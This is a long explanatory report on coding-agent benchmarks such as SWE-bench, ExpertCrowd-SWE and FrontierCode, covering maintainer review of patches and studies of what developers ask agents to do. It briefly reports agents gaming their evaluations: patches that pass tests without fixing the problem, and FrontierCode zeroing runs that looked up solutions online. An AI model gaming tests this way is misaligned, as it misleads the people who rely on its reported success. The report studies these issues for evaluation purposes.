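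Only two of the nine benchmarks define the ability they measure clearly enough for the researchers to record it without inference. Nobody can check whether the tasks cover an ability that the creators haven't named. The broadest labels are also used for narrow tasks. In SWE-bench Multilingual, "software engineering" means resolving GitHub issues in nine programming languages. The tasks usually require changing a program, but SWE-Atlas also includes questions about existing code.

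Terminal-Bench, one of the two benchmarks that all three companies use, includes tasks other than changing a codebase. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes the 89 tasks in version 2.0, which include configuring systems, training models and debugging environments. Each task has a written instruction, an isolated computing environment, tests and a reference solution. *TerminalWorld* (2026), which presents a competing benchmark, argues that the tasks in such benchmarks often differ from what developers ordinarily do in a terminal.

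### Newly written tasks

DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, has 113 tasks that people wrote from scratch instead of adapting old pull requests, so no solution existed online for a model to memorize. The tasks cover 91 open-source repositories in five languages. Their handwritten tests check the software's behavior rather than its implementation.

Its scores are already too close to rank the leading models. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that on October 4, 2026, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash all scored between 71.4% and 72.3% on version 1.1.

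Their own benchmark, built at the freelance marketplace Toptal, separates the same four models by almost 35 points. It has 100 tasks that engineers wrote for codebases they know well. The median request is 148 words long, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines. Each task's author also wrote a list of weighted criteria, so an agent can earn partial credit:

- The basic score is the sum of *w* × *c* over all criteria, where *c* is the score on a criterion, from 0 to 1, and *w* is its weight. The weights add up to 1.
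- Some criteria are blockers, which cover essential properties. If a patch fails one, its score cannot exceed a cap, such as 0.60. A patch that would otherwise earn 0.85 then gets 0.60.
- Fourteen tasks also have gates, such as a rule against changing the project's own tests. A patch that fails a gate gets zero.

Each grader had to score the reference solution exactly 1, and score both the untouched code and a patch that only added a comment 0. For 35 tasks, the grader also had to accept an alternative valid solution, which directly checked for the fault that OpenAI found in the Pylint task.

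Vrdoljak and colleagues ran each model five times on each task in October 2026. The last column gives the share of runs that met every criterion.

| Model | Average score | Runs with full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 3.0% |
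| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | 1.0% |

The difference between the top two is not statistically significant. On average, their patches do much of what the engineer asked, but only about a quarter do all of it. An all-or-nothing benchmark would count the rest as failures.

These figures are weak evidence of how often agents succeed on ordinary requests, because the researchers chose the final 100 tasks for being hard for current models. They also discarded and repeated runs that hit a limit on steps or output, including 27 by Claude Opus 5.5 and 55 by Gemini 3.8 Flash. A user would probably count such a run as a failure, so those two models' scores may be slightly too high.

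Like Verified and Pro, ExpertCrowd-SWE never requires the agent to find out what the person making the request wants. Its rules exclude tasks that are hard because the request or the repository lacks a necessary fact. The agent may still have to discover a project's unwritten conventions by reading the code.

### Harnesses and reference solutions

The table above compares models, but each one worked through a harness, and the harness can change the score substantially. *Position*, the paper on the mismatch between benchmarks and agents, lists Terminal-Bench results for Claude Opus 4.6 in nine harnesses. The model solved 79.8% of the tasks in ForgeCode and 58.0% in Anthropic's own Claude Code. Maria Gorinova and five colleagues wrote the paper at Tessl, which sells tools for coding agents.

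Tessl benefits if customers believe that the software around a model matters, but these figures come from a public leaderboard. OpenAI reported an even larger gap in 2024. GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of SWE-bench, ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the harness. The gap could be smaller in everyday use, because developers can tune a harness to a public benchmark.

Evaluators have two main ways to limit the problem. They can put every model in the same harness, though it may suit some models better than others. DeepSWE gives each model a single tool for running commands, and the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* uses one setup for all models. Evaluators can instead give each model the kind of tools its maker designed it for, as Vrdoljak and colleagues do. This is closer to normal use, but part of the difference in scores may come from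 the tools. *Position* calls for leaderboards to record the versions of the model, harness, environment and tasks, and to require at least one extra result in which something other than the model changes.

The second complaint in *Position* is that benchmarks compare an agent's work with a single reference solution and so penalize equally good alternatives. This is too strong for SWE-bench, which accepts any patch that passes the tests, but it holds when the tests depend on details of the reference solution. OpenAI's first audit gives a rough idea of how often this happens. Overly specific tests affected 35.5% of the 138 tasks it examined, or about 10% of all tasks in Verified. The true share may be higher, since the audit skipped tasks that o3 solved reliably.

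Such tests are also hard to avoid when a request leaves the design open. If a user asks for a new programming interface, a test has to call its functions by some name. A benchmark can specify the name in advance, as Pro does, but then the agent no longer designs that part of the interface. *Position* proposes testing for general properties that any good solution should have, but concedes that nobody yet knows how to state all of these properties in a form a program can check.

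### What automatic tests do well

Despite these faults, automatic tests give consistent results. When Vrdoljak and colleagues repeated their whole benchmark, the uncertainty from one run to the next was at most 1.9 points for any model. The uncertainty from the choice of tasks was larger, at 3.3 to 5.5 points, so a gap of two or three points between models may disappear with a different set of tasks.

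Automatic grading also takes little human time once the tests exist. The ExpertCrowd-SWE results cover 3,495 runs from ten days in October. At half an hour per patch, a human reviewer would need about 1,750 hours to review them all. Writing good tests takes a lot of work, as the audits show, but the builders do it once and can then test every new model.

The grading is objective in the sense that a patch gets the same verdict whichever company's model wrote it, whereas a human reviewer might be tired or distrust code from an AI. The person who wrote the tests still decided what counts as correct, but others can inspect that decision when the benchmark is public, which is how an outsider could find the "is not one of" error in Pro. Ganhotra notes that nobody outside OpenAI can examine "Expert-SWE (Internal)", the benchmark on which the company reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5.

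Large differences in scores are also more trustworthy than small ones. Flawed tests and memorized patches could explain a six-point rise on Verified, but even combined with Verified's easier tasks, they could hardly explain the whole increase from 1.96% on the original SWE-bench to 80.9% on Verified. Brand and Denain consider a very high score on Verified strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python repositories on their own.

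Publishing a benchmark's tasks lets outsiders check them, but the tasks may then end up in training data. ExpertCrowd-SWE publishes 24 tasks with their graders and keeps 76 private, so outsiders can inspect how the grading works but have to trust Toptal for most of the score.

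## Whether maintainers would merge patches that pass the tests

A patch that passes a benchmark's tests counts as a success, but a project's maintainers might still reject it. The tests may have missed a bug, or the code may ignore the project's conventions. Researchers can find out how often this happens by asking maintainers whether they would merge such patches.

### METR's review experiment

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published an experiment of this kind in March 2026, using patches for SWE-bench Verified. It recruited four maintainers: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator), and one from pytest (a testing tool). These projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

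The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. They also reviewed 47 of the human-written gold patches. METR didn't reveal which patches came from a model, so a general distrust of AI should have had little effect. A maintainer could still have recognized a model's style or remembered an old patch.

The maintainer either accepted each patch or requested changes, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable. METR made allowances for the agents by removing leftover debugging files and by telling the maintainers to ignore the usual requirement to add tests, since nobody had prompted the agents to write proper ones.

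METR counted any patch that failed the benchmark's tests as rejected. This could be unfair to the agents, since OpenAI's audit found that some of Verified's tests reject valid solutions. As a check, maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches for 27 issues and found that the tests had wrongly rejected valid work on only one issue. Adjusting for such errors barely changed the results, although METR hadn't chosen the 31 patches at random.

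### Correcting for inconsistent reviewers

The maintainers accepted 68% of the gold patches, even though their projects had merged all of them. They rated the average gold patch as 90% of the way to being mergeable, which suggests that many of the rejections were over minor issues. Reviewers can disagree about those, and a project's standards can change.

METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the corrected rate is 34 / 68, or 50%. This correction works if maintainers accept a mergeable patch with probability *b* and never accept a bad one. If *t* is the true share of mergeable patches, they will then accept a share *m* = *bt*, so *t* = *m*/*b*. In practice, maintainers probably accept some bad patches, which makes the corrected rate too high. If they recognized some of the gold patches, 68% is too high an estimate of *b*,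 which makes the corrected rate too low.

Before this correction, the models' scores were 34.9 percentage points lower with maintainers as judges than with automatic tests. After it, the gap was 24.2 points. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, while maintainers accepted its patches on about 23%, or 34% after correction. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass, though the corrected averages give a figure of about 42%.

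The correction is less precise than it looks, because METR treats the 68% as exact when calculating its margins of error. The 68% comes from only 47 gold patches, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. That would put the corrected gap between about 16 and 30 points, which is large even at the low end.

The gap also varied by project. It was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so the experiment can't show whether pytest has unusually high standards or that maintainer does.

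METR also expressed the results as a time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the model succeeds at it 50% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when tests graded the patches and 8 minutes when maintainers did. These estimates are rough because most tasks in Verified are short and similar in length, but they show how much a forecast based on benchmark scores can depend on how the patches are graded.

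### Reasons for rejection

The maintainers rejected patches mainly for failing to fix the problem, for breaking other code, or for poor code quality, such as needlessly long code or a style that didn't match the project's. The mix of reasons varied by model.

Maintainers accepted many more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, 3.7 Sonnet also produced more patches that passed the tests but, in the maintainers' view, didn't properly fix the problem. Claude Opus 4 had hardly any more patches accepted than 3.7 Sonnet, but on many tasks where 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, Opus 4 passed them and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

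Complaints about quality are partly a matter of taste, but a patch that doesn't fix the problem has failed, even though it passed the tests. A study by Wang and colleagues, which *Position* cites, found similar failures without human reviewers. Of the patches that SWE-bench counted as resolved, 7.8% failed other tests that the projects' developers had written. The study also found that 29.6% behaved differently from the gold patch, but this is harder to interpret because a different behavior can be equally correct.

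METR found only weak evidence that the gap between test-based scores and maintainers' decisions is widening, and five models are too few to establish a trend. Scores based on the tests rose 9.6 points a year faster than scores based on maintainers' decisions, with a standard error of 5.5 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best available at release. For scikit-learn alone, the gap narrowed over time.

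### One attempt without feedback

The agents had one attempt at each task and never saw the maintainers' comments. Programmers normally revise a patch that needs changes, and the gold patches were the versions that projects had merged after any such revisions. METR therefore warns against treating the experiment as a fair comparison between people and AI.

It also says the results don't show that agents are incapable of writing mergeable patches. Better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. An agent that writes a new function when the project already has a suitable one may use that one if its prompt tells it to look first. Bugs that the tests miss are harder to fix through instructions, because someone has to notice them before the agent can fix them. The time a maintainer spends finding them also reduces any time saved by using the agent.

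The maintainers also had to review the patches without continuous integration, the automatic checks that projects normally run on every pull request, because METR couldn't run these on the old versions of the code. METR told them only that the patches had passed some tests. This may have made them more cautious, but they reviewed the gold patches under the same conditions, so the correction should remove part of the effect.

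All the agents used a single harness, and the newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025. Later models may do much better. The tasks were also small, with gold patches averaging about 17 changed lines in METR's sample. Reviewers have more to object to in a larger patch, so the gap could be wider for bigger tasks.

### Pull requests in live projects

*Position* cites AIDev, a dataset by Li and colleagues of 456,000 pull requests that agents wrote in 61,000 GitHub repositories. Projects accepted between 35% and 64% of them. *Position* contrasts this with scores above 70% on SWE-bench Verified and treats the difference as further evidence that benchmarks overstate success.

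A resolve rate, though, counts every task in a benchmark, whereas AIDev's acceptance rate counts only submitted pull requests. If an agent writes 100 patches, 40 of them good enough to merge, and its user submits them all, projects will accept 40%. If the user first discards 40 of the 60 bad ones, the acceptance rate rises to 67%, although the agent is no better. Users can also ask an agent to correct a patch before submitting it, whereas METR's agents never had the chance to make corrections.

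Other differences could lower the acceptance rate. A maintainer may decline a sound patch because nobody wants the feature or someone else has already fixed the bug. SWE-bench has no such tasks, because each task comes from a change that its project merged. The rate also depends on the choice of projects. In a personal repository, the person who asked the agent for the change may also merge it, while a popular library may have several strict reviewers.

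Before correction, METR's maintainers accepted about 39% of the patches that had passed the tests. That is within AIDev's range, but the tasks, projects and users differ so much that the agreement may be a coincidence. A fairer comparison would follow the same kinds of request in the same projects and record the patches that users threw away. *Position* itself calls acceptance a "delayed and confounded" signal, meaning that it arrives late and reflects more than the quality of the agent's work.

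### Turning a maintainer's standards into a test

Asking maintainers to review every patch from every new model would be slow and expensive. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for which maintainers instead write down their standards in advance. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, made the benchmark. The first version had 150 tasks from 36 open-source repositories, and the maintainers who wrote them spent more than 40 hours on each.

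The agent receives the project's rules for testing and style and a short description of the change, about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro. Its patch is graded against a list of criteria. Some are blockers, which a patch must meet for the maintainer to merge it. Failing any blocker reduces the score to zero, whereas ExpertCrowd-SWE only caps the score. If a patch passes all the blockers, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets, including minor ones such as readability.

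Several of FrontierCode's checks cover parts of a review that ordinary benchmark tests leave out. FrontierCode runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there doesn't detect the problem. It can also limit which files a patch may change and how many lines it may add. A language model grades the patch's style and design against the maintainer's written criteria.

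Another check addresses the problem in the Pylint task, whose tests required a function name that the task didn't state. Before FrontierCode's tests run, a language model adapts them to the names in the agent's patch. This lets agents design more of the solution themselves, but the model could adapt a test wrongly.

One task, from a C++ project called jsonschema, shows how a patch can work and still fail. The agent has to create a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning the program prints. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 printed the first line through the new function and sent the others directly to standard error. The user sees the same text either way, but if a programmer later changes the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of these warnings will go there. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the patch scores zero.

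A different maintainer might have merged that patch and tidied it up later. METR's baseline shows how much such judgments vary. Written criteria make scores consistent by settling on one answer, but they don't remove the disagreement, and the scores can still reflect an unusually strict reviewer.

To catch bad criteria, each task's author tests them with a deliberately incomplete solution, which should fail, and a valid alternative, which should pass. Lu and colleagues report an 81% reduction in errors, which they describe in one place as fewer wrongly accepted patches than in SWE-bench Pro and in another as fewer patches wrongly accepted or wrongly rejected than in other leading benchmarks. Cognition keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination, so outsiders can't easily check the claim. Berndt and colleagues consider this kind of grading a good starting point but say researchers still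 have to establish whether the scores measure code quality.

### FrontierCode scores in late 2026

In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led the first version of FrontierCode with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that 13.4% with the 29.3% Claude Fable 5 scored the same month. Version 1.1 also gives zero to runs that use the internet unfairly, such as by looking up a solution, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

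Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version of the benchmark on October 27. Compared with version 1.1, it draws on 55% more repositories and has 43% more blockers, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average. Some of the new criteria test thoroughness. For example, if the request describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a similar part, the agent should fix both. An agent can find the second bug by reading the code, unlike the extra requirements in the SymPy task.

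The table shows Cognition's results and those for two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, from *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). The version 1.1 scores appear to be for its 100 hardest tasks.

| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 41.1% | – |
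| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% |

Claude Opus 5.5 scored only 9 points lower on the harder version, while Kimi K3 scored more than 26 points lower. Models with similar scores on version 1.1 can therefore differ greatly when the changes are larger and the standards stricter. The top scores are not fully comparable, because Fable 5.2 ran at a very high effort setting and Carbon at medium. More effort doesn't always raise scores, since Fable 5.2 did worse at its maximum setting, which cost $44.70 per task, than at the setting below. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which these comparisons don't include.

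The score of 49.1% is an average across all patches, not the share that were mergeable. Patches that fail a blocker score zero and the others score at most 100%, so at least 49.1% of patches passed every blocker. If the passing patches averaged 90%, about 55% of all patches passed.

This share also cannot be compared directly with METR's corrected rate of 34% to show how much agents have improved, because FrontierCode's tasks are harder and its standard may be higher than that of ordinary review. In 80% of the version 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, partly because Cognition's checks found overlooked problems in the original changes. Grading the original human patches by the same criteria would show how many fall short and provide a baseline like METR's.

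People have also judged the newest models' work directly, though on a different kind of task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, the research organization where Hong works. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. This is a reason not to assume the latest models satisfy human reviewers, but it doesn't measure how many of their patches a maintainer would merge.

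## What engineers ask coding agents to do

In all the benchmarks described so far, an agent has to change a program, and its patch is evaluated with tests or against a maintainer's standards. People also ask coding agents for many other things, and researchers have begun to sort and count their recorded messages.

### Sessions in JetBrains editors

*Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026), a paper by JetBrains researchers, analyzed 4,782 sessions from the company's code editors. Each session is one conversation between a developer and an agent, and the sessions contain about 14,000 developer messages in total. A language model sorted the messages into 16 types, such as bug fix, new feature, planning, code review and running a command. If a message contained several requests, the model classified it by the main one.

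The researchers ran the tasks in SWE-bench Pro through the same classifier. New features (54.7%) and bug fixes (39.1%) together made up 93.8% of the tasks. Among the developers' messages, new features (18.9%) and bug fixes (25.9%) made up 44.8%. In the other messages, developers asked the agent to explain code, plan a change, review or restructure existing work, or run something.

Some of the study's figures cover all sessions, and others cover only the long ones, which contain three or more messages. Of all sessions, 50.9% contain a single message and 33% are long. Slinko and colleagues base most of their analysis on the long sessions because they are interested in agents that people converse with. In these sessions, 6.1% of messages are questions about how the project's own code works, and 9.7% are general programming questions. The paper doesn't specify whether the 25.9% and 18.9% cover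 all sessions or only the long ones, though their position in the text suggests all sessions. The difference is probably modest, because the long sessions contain roughly 70% of all messages.

The labels are also imprecise. When three models classified the same 100 sessions, each pair agreed on 76.1% of the labels on average, and nobody has checked the classifier against messages labeled by people. Labeling errors could easily move the 44.8% by several points, but they are unlikely to explain the gap between that figure and 93.8%.

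### Scoring a benchmark's match with its users

Slinko and colleagues propose a score for how closely a benchmark resembles a group of users. It compares their distributions of messages per session, types of request, and transitions from one type to the next.

The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. If *P* is the users' distribution, *Q* is the benchmark's and *M* is the average of the two, the divergence is ½KL(*P*‖*M*) + ½KL(*Q*‖*M*). KL(*P*‖*M*) is the sum of *p* × log₂(*p*/*m*) over all categories, where *p* and *m* are a category's shares in *P* and *M*. Subtracting the divergence from 1 gives a similarity, and the score is 100 times the geometric mean of the three similarities, (*S*₁ × *S*₂ × *S*₃)^(1/3).

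Suppose every user sends two messages, a request for a change and then a question about the code. A benchmark also has two messages per task, but both request changes.

- Session length matches exactly, so its similarity is 1.
- The users' requests are 50% changes and 50% questions, while the benchmark's are all changes. The average distribution is 75% and 25%, the divergence is ½(0.208 + 0.415) = 0.311, and the similarity is 0.689.
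- The score counts the start and end of a session as steps. Users go from start to change, change to question, and question to end. The benchmark goes from start to change, change to change, and change to end. One transition in three matches, so the similarity is 0.333.

The benchmark scores 100 × (1 × 0.689 × 0.333)^(1/3), or about 61. If each task had only one message, the similarity in length would be 0, and so would the score.

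SWE-bench Pro gets zero because each of its tasks has one message, and the target includes only sessions with at least three. It would do much better against a target covering all JetBrains sessions, since half of them also have just one message.

### Splitting one task into several requests

To raise the score, the researchers developed SWE-TaskFlow, which turns existing benchmark tasks into conversations. A language model splits each task description into three successive messages, which together must keep every requirement and add none. The method can also insert questions about the code, each with a hidden reference answer. The repository and the final tests stay the same. Splitting the descriptions alone gave a score of 59.6 on 700 of Pro's 731 public tasks, and adding questions raised it to 77.8.

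In a pilot, GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.7 Flash each attempted these 700 tasks three times with the original description and three times with the split one. Splitting the description roughly doubled the cost of running the agents. The changes in resolve rate were mixed and mostly no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

The pilot suggests that spreading requirements over several messages does little harm if the agents eventually receive them all, as they did here. It can't show how agents handle vague requests or complaints about their work, because the messages were fixed in advance. It also can't rule out a small effect on the resolve rate, because the researchers ran no significance tests and OpenAI estimates that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken. A task with an impossible test fails however the request is delivered, so such tasks make real differences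 harder to see.

The result also limits what a benchmark's builders can conclude from the alignment score. A closer match with users didn't lead to clearly different conclusions about which models resolve more tasks, and the pilot didn't test whether it makes the results better predictors of success in actual use. The pilot did reveal a cost that users would notice but a resolve rate doesn't show. The added questions provided a second measure, the share answered correctly, which ranged from 69.8% to 83.0% across models. Slinko and colleagues have no equivalent measure for planning or code review, because it is unclear how a program could check the answers.

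### Other records of use

Three larger collections allow a comparison. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains almost 18,000 sessions with 229,000 prompts, from public repositories whose developers had installed Entire, a tool that saves agent sessions alongside the code. *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,579 sessions, also from public repositories, in which 899 developers used GitHub Copilot or the assistant built into the code editor Cursor. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) draws on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026.

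| Study | What it counts | New code | Fixing | Questions and planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slinko and colleagues | Main request in each message | 18.9% | 25.9% | 15.8%, long sessions only, without planning |
| Baumann and colleagues | Main request in each message | 12.1% | 12.1% | 18.2%, existing code only |
| Tang and colleagues | Every request in each message | 5.9% | 24.0% | 19.2% |
| Anthropic | Main activity of each session | 25% | 26% | 14% |

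The share of new code varies so much partly because the studies count different things. If a developer asks for a feature and then sends nine corrections, Anthropic would probably count one session of building, while Tang and colleagues would count one request for new code and nine of other kinds. In their data, 15.9% of opening messages were requests for something new, compared with 4.0% of later messages. Many of the later messages were very short, such as "Nope, still gray." The most common request, at 24.8%, was to modify existing or unfinished code.

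The results also depend on how requests are categorized. Baumann and colleagues find that understanding existing code is the most common specific request in SWE-chat. Slinko and colleagues applied their own classifier to a sample of long SWE-chat sessions and found that running commands and planning were the most common. Baumann and colleagues also put 31.5% of prompts under "other", partly because their classifier saw each prompt without the conversation around it.

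A third choice is how much weight to give heavy users. OpenAI's study of Codex, *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), calculates each user's mix of requests and then averages across users, so a person who sends thousands of messages counts no more than one who sends ten. Users in the study also ask Codex about existing code and have it configure environments, manage repositories and edit documentation.

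None of the three collections in the table represents engineers in general. SWE-chat covers only developers who chose to publish their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository. It also omits sessions in which the developer abandoned everything the agent did. *Programming by Chat* excludes command-line agents such as Claude Code, and 67.3% of its repositories have a single contributor. Anthropic excludes automated runs and sessions inside other companies' editors, and some of its users aren't software engineers.

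Despite these differences, every study finds a substantial share of requests that a patch can't answer. In a quarter of SWE-chat sessions, people wrote all the committed code themselves and used the agent for things like explanations and debugging. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from 14,603 coding sessions recorded in June and July 2026. It finds that SWE-bench focuses more on debugging than users do.

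The mix can also change quickly. In Anthropic's data, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in seven months. The share spent operating software, such as deploying or monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21%, and the share spent writing documents and analyzing data rose from about 10% to 20%. The total amount of debugging may not have fallen, because use of coding agents was growing. The shift could come from better models that leave fewer bugs, or from new users with different jobs. A benchmark that matched the sessions of October 2025 would have had about 70% too many debugging tasks by April 2026.

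### Requests that omit the desired behavior

Even when users ask for a patch, they tend to give less information than benchmark tasks do. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 opening requests from an early version of SWE-chat with 1,229 task descriptions from SWE-bench Verified and Pro. It recorded whether each bug report included the problem, the desired behavior, steps to reproduce the bug, details of the computer environment, and other information. For feature requests, it recorded whether they included the requested feature, the motivation, and other information.

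Eighty-eight percent of the real requests gave only the problem or feature, sometimes with extras such as a link or a date, compared with 7% of the benchmark descriptions. The real requests were shorter, averaging 1,427 characters compared with 1,672 to 2,776 in four benchmarks, but the main difference was that they lacked particular kinds of information.

The researchers then rewrote 381 benchmark tasks to resemble real requests in content and style, keeping the same code and tests. Across seven models, the average resolve rate was 6.4 percentage points lower on the rewritten tasks. The drop was 9.1 points for bug fixes and 3.7 for features. MiMo V2.5 Pro moved from fourth place to second, so rankings based on the original descriptions can also be misleading.

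Further tests with four of the models showed that casual wording was not the main cause. Rewriting a description in a casual style without removing information had no significant effect. Removing the reproduction steps, environment details and extras from bug reports made little difference either. Removing the desired behavior lowered the resolve rate by another 8.0 points. In feature requests, removing the motivation lowered the rate by 3.4 points on average, though the drop was clear for only one model.

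If an agent fixing the bug in Python's log files is told only that backups have stopped, and not what should happen instead, it can choose between several reasonable repairs, but only one may pass the project's tests. Part of the 6.4-point drop could therefore come from sensible guesses that a user would accept or could correct with one more message. The experiment allowed no second message, and asking for missing information is a separate ability.

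The seven models didn't include leading ones such as GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5. A stronger model might infer more from the code, but the experiment shows little sign of this. Every model lost between 10% and 16% of its original score, and the strongest of the seven lost as many percentage points as any other.

### Work that engineers keep for themselves

The main objection to building benchmarks from these records is that the records show what people already trust agents with, rather than what the job contains. Suppose an engineer's work is half debugging and half design, and the engineer gives an agent 80% of the debugging and 20% of the design. The agent's records will then be 80% debugging and 20% design. A benchmark that copied these proportions would give design far too little weight, and would test it even less if people trusted agents with less of it.

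There is good evidence that engineers choose this way. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) is based on observations of 13 experienced developers and a survey of 99. These developers used agents for straightforward and repetitive tasks but not for complex tasks or core business logic, the rules central to what a company's software does. In *AI Where It Matters* (Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues, 2025), a study of 860 developers, respondents used AI heavily for coding and testing but wanted clear limits on its role in work such as mentoring. In an earlier study of its own employees, Anthropic found that engineers tend to delegate work that is easy to check, low-stakes or boring. Most employees said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work.

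Agents have improved since 2025, but a newer survey also finds that people keep some work for themselves. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. When asked why they sometimes work without an agent, 59% said doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, and 51% said they wanted to understand the problem deeply or practice a skill. Neither reason necessarily reflects distrust, so a type of work can be rare in the records even if agents are good at it.

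Correcting for these choices would be difficult. Respondents most often gave agents a lot of autonomy in testing (53%) and documentation (51%), and least often in security (39%) and planning (34%). But the type of activity explained only 2.1% of the variation in their autonomy ratings, while differences between developers explained 27.6%. Autonomy isn't the same as the amount of work delegated, but these results suggest that no single delegation rate for planning or testing would fit everyone.

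Anthropic found that 27% of its employees' Claude-assisted work consisted of tasks nobody would have done without Claude, such as building nice-to-have dashboards. A task's share of requests would therefore be a misleading estimate of its share of engineers' work before coding agents, even if every engineer delegated in the same way.

The mix of requests is still the right target for a company that wants to know whether its agent serves current users, so the objection matters little there. It is much more serious when someone uses the same benchmark to estimate how much of an engineer's job an agent can do. Studies of working time are a better basis for that estimate, since they include the design work and meetings that never reach an agent. Requests can show that a kind of work matters to users, as questions about existing code clearly do, but work that users don't request may also be important.

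How often a request appears in the records is also a poor guide to its importance. Slinko and colleagues point out that choosing tasks to match common requests leaves almost no rare ones, including commands that could destroy data and reviews of security-sensitive code. They recommend testing those separately and reporting the results apart from the main score.

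## Finding out what to build

Engineers rarely start a task knowing everything they need. An agent can find some of the missing facts by reading the code. For others, it has to notice that something is missing, work out which colleague knows it, and ask. SWE-bench and its successors don't test this, because their agents have nobody to ask.

### Whom engineers ask

In *Information Needs in Collocated Software Development Teams*, Ko, DeLine and Venolia (2007) watched 17 Microsoft developers at work for about 90 minutes each and noted what information they looked for. Coworkers were the most frequent source. Apart from keeping up with each other's work, developers mainly asked coworkers about failures they couldn't explain and about design, such as what the program was supposed to do or why someone had written the code a particular way. One developer shouted across the hall to ask whether "B"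 was a legal letter in a license key.

Most of this design knowledge existed only in people's minds. One developer described long meetings where the team agreed on a design, and a specification that recorded the decision but never the reasons for it. Developers rarely searched the design documents because they expected them to be wrong or out of date.

Asking a coworker was usually quick. *The Next IDE* (Venolia, 2010) reports that finding out what a colleague was working on took one minute on average and 11 minutes at most. But the right person was often unavailable, and 15 of the 17 developers put off a decision because they lacked design knowledge. Ko and colleagues warn that their recorded search times are probably too short, because developers gave up for the time being on many of the longest searches.

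Those developers worked in the same building as their colleagues, while *Understanding coordination in global software engineering* covers a company whose teams are spread over several countries. Its employees spent 8 hours and 54 minutes a week in unscheduled meetings, over an hour more than in scheduled ones. The low availability of key people was again a barrier, and teams split between Norway and China had only two or three working hours a day in common.

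People also often fail to find out what to build. Researchers surveyed 228 companies in 10 countries in 2014 and 2015, and the most frequent problem with requirements was that they were incomplete, followed by poor communication between the project team and the customer. So an agent that sometimes builds the wrong thing is not necessarily worse than an engineer.

### A simulated software company

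One way to test whether agents can find out what to build is to give them simulated colleagues. *TheAgentCompany* (2024), an early example, created an imaginary software startup where agents could use a chat program to message coworkers played by a language model.

*SWE-CoWork*, by Lei, Xuan and colleagues (2026), is a much larger test of this kind for coding agents. It has 101 development assignments, each in a different real repository, and a simulated engineering organization with 26 colleagues. Each colleague has particular responsibilities and knows only some of the facts. The language model GPT-5.6 Terra plays all 26 colleagues, according to *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*, a German article about the benchmark by Cornelißen (2026).

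Suppose an assignment is to add scheduled exports to an accounting program. It would go through these stages:

- The agent receives a short handoff, averaging just over 200 words. This might say that customers want automatic exports and leave out the file format.
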